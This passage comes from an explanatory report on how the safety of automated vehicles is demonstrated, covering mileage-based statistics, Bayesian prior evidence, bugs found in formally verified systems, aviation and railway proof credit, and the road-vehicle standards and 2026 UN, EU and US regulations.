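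A computer can simulate billions of miles of driving, but someone has to validate the simulator. Even a simulator that predicts one planner's accident rate perfectly may be wrong about a new planner. The new planner might, with a probability of 10⁻⁸, perform an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulated drivers may not react like confused humans, and the earlier validation could not have revealed this, because the old planner never made the manoeuvre. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the planner. The motorway simulator whose drivers rarely braked hard is a mild case of the same problem.

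They also reject two popular substitutes, counting disengagements and testing on a fixed list of scenarios. Companies count disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over, because these happen more often than accidents. But a car can drive many miles without one on empty roads, and near misses may bear little relation to accidents in the rare, difficult cases. With a fixed list of scenarios, developers may tune the car to pass, and passing is poor evidence about situations not on the list.

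The argument holds against relying on mileage alone. It also applies to a car that follows RSS, since the proof doesn't cover the code or the sensors. Under the RSS proposal, recordings are enough to test sensing, on the grounds that what a camera sees depends little on the planner. With three independent subsystems, the proposal calls for on the order of 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion. This reduction depends on the subsystems failing independently, which the recordings cannot confirm. If two subsystems each fail in one hour in 100,000 and their failures are independent, they fail together in one hour in 10 billion. Checking that rate directly would take as long as the road test the method was meant to avoid.

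### Evidence from before the first mile

The calculation of 275 million miles assumes the assessor knows nothing about the car beforehand. Zhao and colleagues ask what changes if the assessor already has reasons to trust the car, such as a proof about the part that brings it to a safe stop.

In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only two things: a goal ε, here a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the confidence θ that the car meets it. The method then makes the least favourable assumption that is consistent with this. Cars that meet the goal only just meet it, and the others are only just worse than the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. For 95 percent confidence, their result works out to a distance without a fatality of

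`n = ln(19·(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)`

With the human rate for p, this gives:

| Confidence in the goal before driving | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who starts with even odds that the car is safe enough would thus need about the standard 275 million miles of driving. Strong evidence from design and verification could raise that starting confidence to 90 percent and cut the driving by three quarters, but 69 million miles is still a lot, and 90 percent is high confidence in a car that nobody has driven yet. A proof about the emergency stop does not justify that confidence by itself, because the perception software may never trigger the stop.

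The method can also require many more miles than the conventional calculation when deaths occur. After 43 deaths, the conventional calculation requires 5 billion miles to show a fatality rate 20 percent better than that of human drivers, while Zhao and colleagues require 79 billion with 90 percent prior confidence.

They apply the same approach to software updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99 percent confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's mileage because this calculation doesn't carry over the 90 percent confidence in the goal to the new version. The assessor believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

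So the count does not have to restart after every changed line if somebody can justify 99 percent. Proofs can help justify it. If an update changes only the untrusted controller and leaves the proved monitor and fallback as they were, the new version can't cause a collision that the envelope excludes, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that a simple safety subsystem may keep the whole car's failure rate roughly constant while the learned parts change.

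However, evidence gathered under old conditions counts for less under new ones. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of a car that has driven through the winter and now faces the summer with unchanged software. Bad conditions occur in 14 percent of winter scenarios and 9 percent of summer ones, so they assume 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Under that assumption, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work.

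Another reply is to deploy in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and co-authors on confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with little exposure, predicts safe operation for a limited period, and extends the prediction as evidence accumulates. This limits the harm an unsafe car can do in the meantime, but it doesn't reduce the hours needed for a strong claim.

All of these methods depend on good records. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes, and that makes four errors in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four errors" could equally describe four missed dangers. They show that even an assessor who tries to use such coarse data cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. To tell the errors apart, somebody has to reconstruct what would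 have happened without the intervention, because if the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show the braking was necessary.

### Where the bugs in proved software are

Zhao and colleagues suggest deciding how much confidence a proof should give before a vehicle has driven any miles by looking at how earlier systems with similar proofs performed.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs that keep data consistent across several servers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each had a machine-checked proof. Through code review and testing, the team found 16 bugs:

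| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool can accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A check tests the wrong variable, so it always succeeds |
| The proved protocols | 0 | – |

The team spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, but found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such mistakes, so the proofs had evidently prevented them. The bugs the team did find were in what the proofs assumed. Chapar's algorithm, for instance, assumed a reliable network, but the connecting code used a kind of message that can get lost or arrive twice. If a message arrived twice, a user could see a reply without the request it answered.

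One of the 11 bugs in the first row was in code generated from a proved function. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory. The proof was correct, but it did not cover how much memory the function would need.

Nearly all the bugs were in connecting code, specifications and scripts, though Fonseca and colleagues studied only three research prototypes and did not set out to find bugs in operating systems or hardware. These parts typically came to a few hundred lines, which a tester can cover thoroughly. The team built a toolkit that duplicates and reorders messages, interrupts disk operations and returns false errors from the operating system. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

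The corresponding code in the corridor robot's software is the drivers behind the six outside functions that the sandbox calls. A tester could delay, duplicate, or drop the readings sent to these drivers and check that the robot stops.

Random testing of C compilers gave similar results. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in CompCert's front end, the unproved part that reads the source program, and these made the compiler silently produce wrong code. One made a comparison of −1 with a value of 0 or 1 come out false instead of true. Two other bugs came from the formal description of PowerPC processors, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof therefore held even when the number was too large, but the assembler, which runs next, rejected it.

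Six years of processor time found no wrong code from CompCert's proved optimisation stages, although every other compiler tested had bugs in those stages. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of that code. A reply to *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post about later tests, mentions missing cases after CompCert gained support for longer integers. In those cases the compiler stopped with an internal error, which is inconvenient but does not put a wrong program into a vehicle.

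kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that 105 million test executions of the Lean version of zlib produced no memory errors in the application code. The tests also found two bugs, including the overflow in Lean's runtime, but both were outside what the proofs cover.

Some developers now plan to test programs even after proving them. *Keel* (2026) describes a proved program that checks safety certificates for code entering the Linux kernel. Its developers fuzzed it with altered certificates to test whether the compiled program behaves on real memory as their formal definition of C predicts. Using the same certificates, they found five bugs in another project's checker. Several let a certificate trigger an invalid memory access, and the smallest such certificate was 180 bytes long.

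A proof can also cover too few of the ways software is used. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives an example based on the method behind Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries. A fuzz test opens a file, reads from it once and closes it. The proof made from that test succeeds for every input up to 64 MB. The library can still read past the end of its memory, because of a fault that a single read from the beginning never triggers. A proof or test of control software has the same weakness if it covers only the first cycle.

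The verification tools need testing as well. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C, the analyser that helped to verify the aircraft position code. Fuzzing also exposed bugs in commercial tools that compare chip designs with C programs, and manufacturers approve designs based on those tools' results.

Specifications are harder to test because there is no second program to compare them with. Fonseca and colleagues suggest deliberately breaking the program to see whether the proof fails. They changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the proof still succeeded. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about this and had never meant to guarantee the filtering. Users who expected each request to take effect exactly once would therefore have been wrong to rely on the proof for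 that. The same method works on a vehicle's model. Deleting the safety controller from the faulty car's model left one of its proofs intact.

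## What a regulator or certifier asks for

An aviation authority has to certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly it, and in Europe and Japan a new type of car needs approval too. The approving authority bases its decision on a file of evidence about the whole product. A theorem is at most one item in that file, alongside test reports, design documents and audits. A good reviewer will spend more time on the theorem's assumptions than on its proof.

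### One requirement from hazard to approval

Suppose a manufacturer seeks approval for the car in the RSS example, which needs a gap of 78.1 m at 25 m/s. The evidence for that one requirement might look like this:

| Step | What the developer supplies | What a proof can add |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | "The car fails to brake for slower traffic" | Nothing, because someone has to think of the hazard |
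| Requirement | "If the gap is below d_min, brake at 4 m/s² or more within 1 s" | The requirement prevents the collision in the model |
| Design | Time limits: 0.3 s for perception, 0.1 s for the decision, 0.6 s for the brakes | The parts together meet the requirement |
| Code | A C function that calculates d_min | The function follows the formula, with a margin for rounding |
| Tests | Runs on the car's own computer and on a track | Nothing, because the tests check what the proof assumes |
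| Tool qualification | Reasons to trust the compiler and the proof tool | The compiler preserves the program's meaning |
| Independent review | A report by people outside the project | Reviewers can check the theorem's statement and leave the steps to a machine |

Developers also have to record how these items depend on each other, which engineers call traceability. If a track test shows that the brakes take 0.7 s to respond, the response time rises to 1.1 s and d_min to 82.1 m. The team should be able to follow the records from the test report to the requirement, the constant in the code and the theorem, all of which need updating.

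The more serious the hazard, the more evidence the developer must provide. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, a team rates how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent harm. If the car has no driver, failing to detect a stationary queue on a motorway gets the worst rating on all three. The requirement to detect the queue therefore falls in ASIL D, the strictest of four classes, where the final assessor must be independent of the department that built the system.

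### Aviation: when a proof can replace a test

Aviation has the most detailed rules on proof. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, lists up to 71 objectives, depending on how serious a failure would be. They cover the whole path from requirements to machine code. Testing to meet them is expensive, and on some projects verification costs up to seven times as much as the rest of development.

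RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, explains how developers can meet some of these objectives with proofs. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and the developer has to justify every assumption. Joyce's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) states that the supplement applies only if a proof replaces some testing. A company that uses proofs only to find bugs doesn't have to give the authority anything extra.

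Airbus had been doing this for years under the previous version of the standard. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, by Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, describes how proof replaced unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time, for a critical application on the A380. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, explains the procedure. During design, engineers write the requirements for each C function in a logical language. After a programmer writes the function, a tool called Caveat tries to prove that it meets those requirements, with an engineer's help if necessary.

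Airbus had to answer three objections before it could get credit for these proofs.

A set of proved properties may leave out part of what the function does. If a function should limit a braking command to 8 m/s², an engineer could prove that the result always lies between 0 and 8, but a function that always returns 0 would also satisfy that property. Developers who use unit tests measure which parts of the code the tests have exercised. In the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A proof covers every input but provides no such measurement, so Airbus had to show, through further proofs and reviews, that its properties described the function's behaviour completely. DO-333 later required developers who drop the tests to show that the requirements are complete and fully verified, and that the code contains no unintended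 data flows or leftover instructions. Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, reports that Airbus and Dassault Aviation have met these objectives with a mixture of proof and review.

The proof tool could be wrong. Aviation rules treat a tool that can insert an error into the product, such as a code generator, more strictly than one that can only miss an error, such as Caveat. To qualify Caveat, Airbus ran it on a representative set of cases and checked that it gave the expected results. Airbus also qualified aiT, which calculates a program's worst-case execution time, and Stackanalyzer, which calculates how much memory the program's tasks need. This is modest evidence for a program whose results replace thousands of tests, and much weaker than the evidence from the verified proof checker in the corridor robot's toolchain.

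The last objection is that Caveat analyzes source code, while unit tests run the compiled program, so they also check the compiler. A developer who drops the tests needs other evidence that compilation preserves the proved properties.

Even with all this, Souyris and colleagues expected to still need many tests on real hardware. Aircraft makers often develop the flight computer and its software together, and software tests reveal hardware defects early. Caveat also examined each function separately, so it could not detect when one function returned feet and its caller expected metres. In 2009, they knew of no affordable way to prove that a whole avionics program met its requirements.

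DO-333 alone did not make proofs routine. NASA expected companies to need more guidance than the supplement gave, so in 2012 it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write worked examples for applicants and authorities, according to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*.

### How CompCert earned its credit

CompCert is a good answer to the compiler objection, and the clearest case is in nuclear power. The German engine maker MTU used CompCert to compile the control software for emergency diesel generators in nuclear power stations, and qualified it under IEC 60880, the nuclear industry's standard for the most critical software. Developers of such programs often switch off compiler optimisations because they distrust them, but MTU could cite a proof that CompCert's optimisations were correct.

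MTU had to supply other evidence for the stages the proof didn't cover. Test suites covered the stage that reads the C program. Because the assembler and linker lie outside the proof, a separate tool compared the finished machine code with CompCert's assembly code. These are sensible places to focus, given the front-end bugs that Yang and colleagues found.

In aviation, CompCert's proof is useful to a company that wants to replace unit tests with proofs about the source code. It adds less for a company that still tests the compiled program against every requirement, because those tests already check the compiler's output.

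### Line 14 of the Paris Métro

The Paris Métro opened its driverless line 14 in October 1998. Matra Transport supplied the control system and developed its safety-critical software with the B method. In B, engineers start with an abstract specification and its invariants, for example that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. They then refine it in steps until it is detailed enough for a program to translate into code. Each step produces statements to prove, and the proofs together establish that the detailed version still obeys the specification.

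Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the method, counted 115,000 lines of B, 86,000 lines of code in the programming language Ada and 27,800 statements to prove. Proof tools proved about 92 percent of the statements automatically, and people proved the rest in about seven person-months, or around 16 proofs per working day. That is far less effort than seL4 took, although the figure leaves out writing the specification and its refinements. The engineers also designed the software for proof from the beginning, and it consists mostly of simple logic.

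Matra dropped unit tests for this software but kept the tests of the complete system. Its developers reported no bugs in the proved software, in those tests or in service. This is the best record of any proved vehicle software, though it comes from the people who built it and covers only the safety-critical part. To guard against corrupted data like that on the A320, the computers attach a check code to each value and put the train into a safe state if a code is wrong.

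The authorities could accept the proof partly because the railway makes its assumptions true:

| What the proof needs | Line 14 | A car in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle stays on its path | Rails hold it there | Tyres may slip, and lanes may be unmarked |
| Nothing unexpected is in the way | Tunnels and platform doors keep people out | Anyone can step into the road |
| Other vehicles behave as assumed | The same system controls the other trains | Strangers drive them |
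| The vehicle knows where the others are | Trains and trackside equipment report positions | The car has to recognise them with cameras, radar or lasers |
| Stopping is safe | Nearly always, because following trains stop too | Not in the fast lane of a motorway |

Line 14 runs in an environment similar to the corridor robot's, but with restricted access. The operator can pay for walls and doors once and keep them for decades, whereas a carmaker has no control over the road. Railway and automotive standards reflect this difference. EN 50128, for many years Europe's standard for railway software, "highly recommends" formal proof for the two most critical levels, while ISO 26262 only "recommends" it for ASIL C and D.

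### Four standards for road vehicles

No single standard covers an automated car. The main ones divide up the hazards:

| Standard | What it deals with | Example | Position on formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Faults in electronics and software | The program calculates d_min wrongly | One recommended method for ASIL C and D, with no recommendation for the lower classes |
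| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise although nothing is broken | The laser beam passes through a glass door | Not required |
| UL 4600 (first edition, 2020) | The safety case for a whole autonomous product | The operator forgets to clean the sensors | No method prescribed, so a proof can serve as evidence |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components | The training data contain too few children | No proof of a network required |

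The distance proof for RSS falls mostly under ISO 21448, because it concerns decisions made when nothing has failed. A proof that the C code calculates the right distance falls under ISO 26262. Developers need to justify both the distance rule and the code, but neither standard requires them to do so mathematically. ISO 21448 calls for developers to search for situations that trigger dangerous behaviour, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

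UL 4600 is built around the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For the RSS car, the main claim might be that it does not run into the vehicle ahead on dry motorways. The argument is that the car keeps its distance and that the distance is sufficient, and the theorem is the evidence for the second part. Each assumption of the theorem becomes a claim that needs its own evidence. Track tests can support the claim that the brakes deliver 4 m/s², but recordings have to support the claim that perception finds the car ahead. A reviewer looks for ways the argument could fail. For instance, if all the brake tests used new tyres, the theorem still holds, but the safety case lacks evidence that the car brakes hard enough on worn ones.

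This format suits proofs well because a theorem's assumptions spell out exactly what else the developer has to show. But it also makes weak arguments easy to disguise. A well-written safety case built around a machine-checked proof can impress a reviewer who doesn't check the evidence for B = 8 m/s².

### The law on automated driving in 2026

These standards are not laws by themselves, but regulators, customers and courts may expect a company to follow them. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first worldwide rules for automated driving, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation (GTR) with the same technical basis. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written by lawyers shortly before the vote, explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. A GTR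 is a template that each country can turn into national law. The United States, China and Canada take part only in the agreement behind the GTR.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect within about a month. The binding text, UN Regulation No. 185, has a later date. The United Nations (2026) sent member countries the official treaty notice on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. It was not yet law anywhere at the start of December 2026.

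Under the new rules, manufacturers must show that an automated car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They need an audited safety management system, credible test facilities (including simulators), a safety case, and a way of monitoring cars on the road and reporting incidents. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, mentions no required proof or single decisive test. A co-chair of the drafting group said that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Draft guidance for the rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers choose how to demonstrate that they meet the human-driver standard, without presuming that any approach is better. So a manufacturer could use a theorem about safe distances or a purely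 statistical argument.

Binding European Union rules have allowed manufacturers since 2022 to get type-approval for fully automated vehicles in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds technical requirements in preparation for lifting this limit for one use, automated valet parking at no more than 30 km/h.

The regulation requires the parking system to "avoid all collisions" with anyone or anything that crosses or blocks its path ahead, which can't be proved as written. At 30 km/h, a car that brakes instantly at 8 m/s² still needs 4.3 m to stop, so it can't avoid a child who steps out 2 m in front of it. A proof would need an assumption about how close to the car someone can appear. The regulation leaves such matters to the manufacturer, which specifies the safety distance, the top speed and the smallest road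 user the system can detect, and to the approval authority, which sets the criteria for passing the tests. In these tests, an object of that smallest size stands behind a curve, on a ramp or in a parking space, and the car has to stop for it.

In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order recalls afterwards. States can also require permits, as California does. The federal standards concern equipment and barely cover driving decisions. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that in June 2026 NHTSA proposed to allow cars without a brake pedal if no human will ever drive them. These cars would still have to meet the usual stopping distances, but the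 agency called whether a car brakes at the right moment "an independent question", so a car could meet the brake standard even if its software never applied the brakes.

The US delegation supported the GTR, but it has no legal force in the US until NHTSA writes a rule. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that countries are expected to start the process of adopting at least part of such a text, or to explain in writing why they can't. A US rule could keep self-certification because the GTR works with either system, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an analysis by the security company AUTOCRYPT. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Until such a rule exists, the federal requirements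 a company must meet before selling a car are the same whether it has a complete chain of proofs or none.

### Can learned components meet these standards?

Sceptics argue that the older standards assume a kind of program unlike a neural network. Traceability requires a path from each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but no group of weights in the motorway network corresponds to "brake below 64.1 m". Coverage also loses its meaning, because a network's program is mostly a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. A handful of tests can exercise every line and reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs. Engineers can define a safe distance in one formula, but nobody can write the requirement for perception, because there is no formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

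Supporters reply that these objectives were only means of gaining confidence, and that others can replace them. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers specify and check the training data much as they would a design. In 2024 the European aviation regulator EASA published similar guidance, called "learning assurance", for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Supporters can also point out that authorities license human drivers after a short test, without tracing how their brains produce decisions. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because an examiner can rely on long experience of how people who pass the test go on to drive, while the retrained motorway network showed that a clean test record can mean little.

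A better argument is that the network need not meet the safety requirement itself. ISO 26262 allows developers to divide a requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. A small monitor with a proved envelope can then meet the full demands of ASIL D, while the learned planner it supervises needs only ordinary quality control. This is the regulatory version of the Simplex arrangement, and it largely answers the sceptics' objections about planning and control.

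Simplex doesn't protect perception. If the monitor gets its distances from a neural network, that network is part of the ASIL D chain again. A separate radar or laser scanner can do some of the work, such as detecting large obstacles, but recognising a school bus with its stop arm out probably requires a learned component. The problem is harder in end-to-end systems, where one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking and may never produce a distance to check. The UN working group has put these systems on the agenda for its meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

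The new UN rules accept statistical evidence in a safety case, so learned perception can pass under them, but it would have difficulty meeting the objectives for the most critical aviation software.
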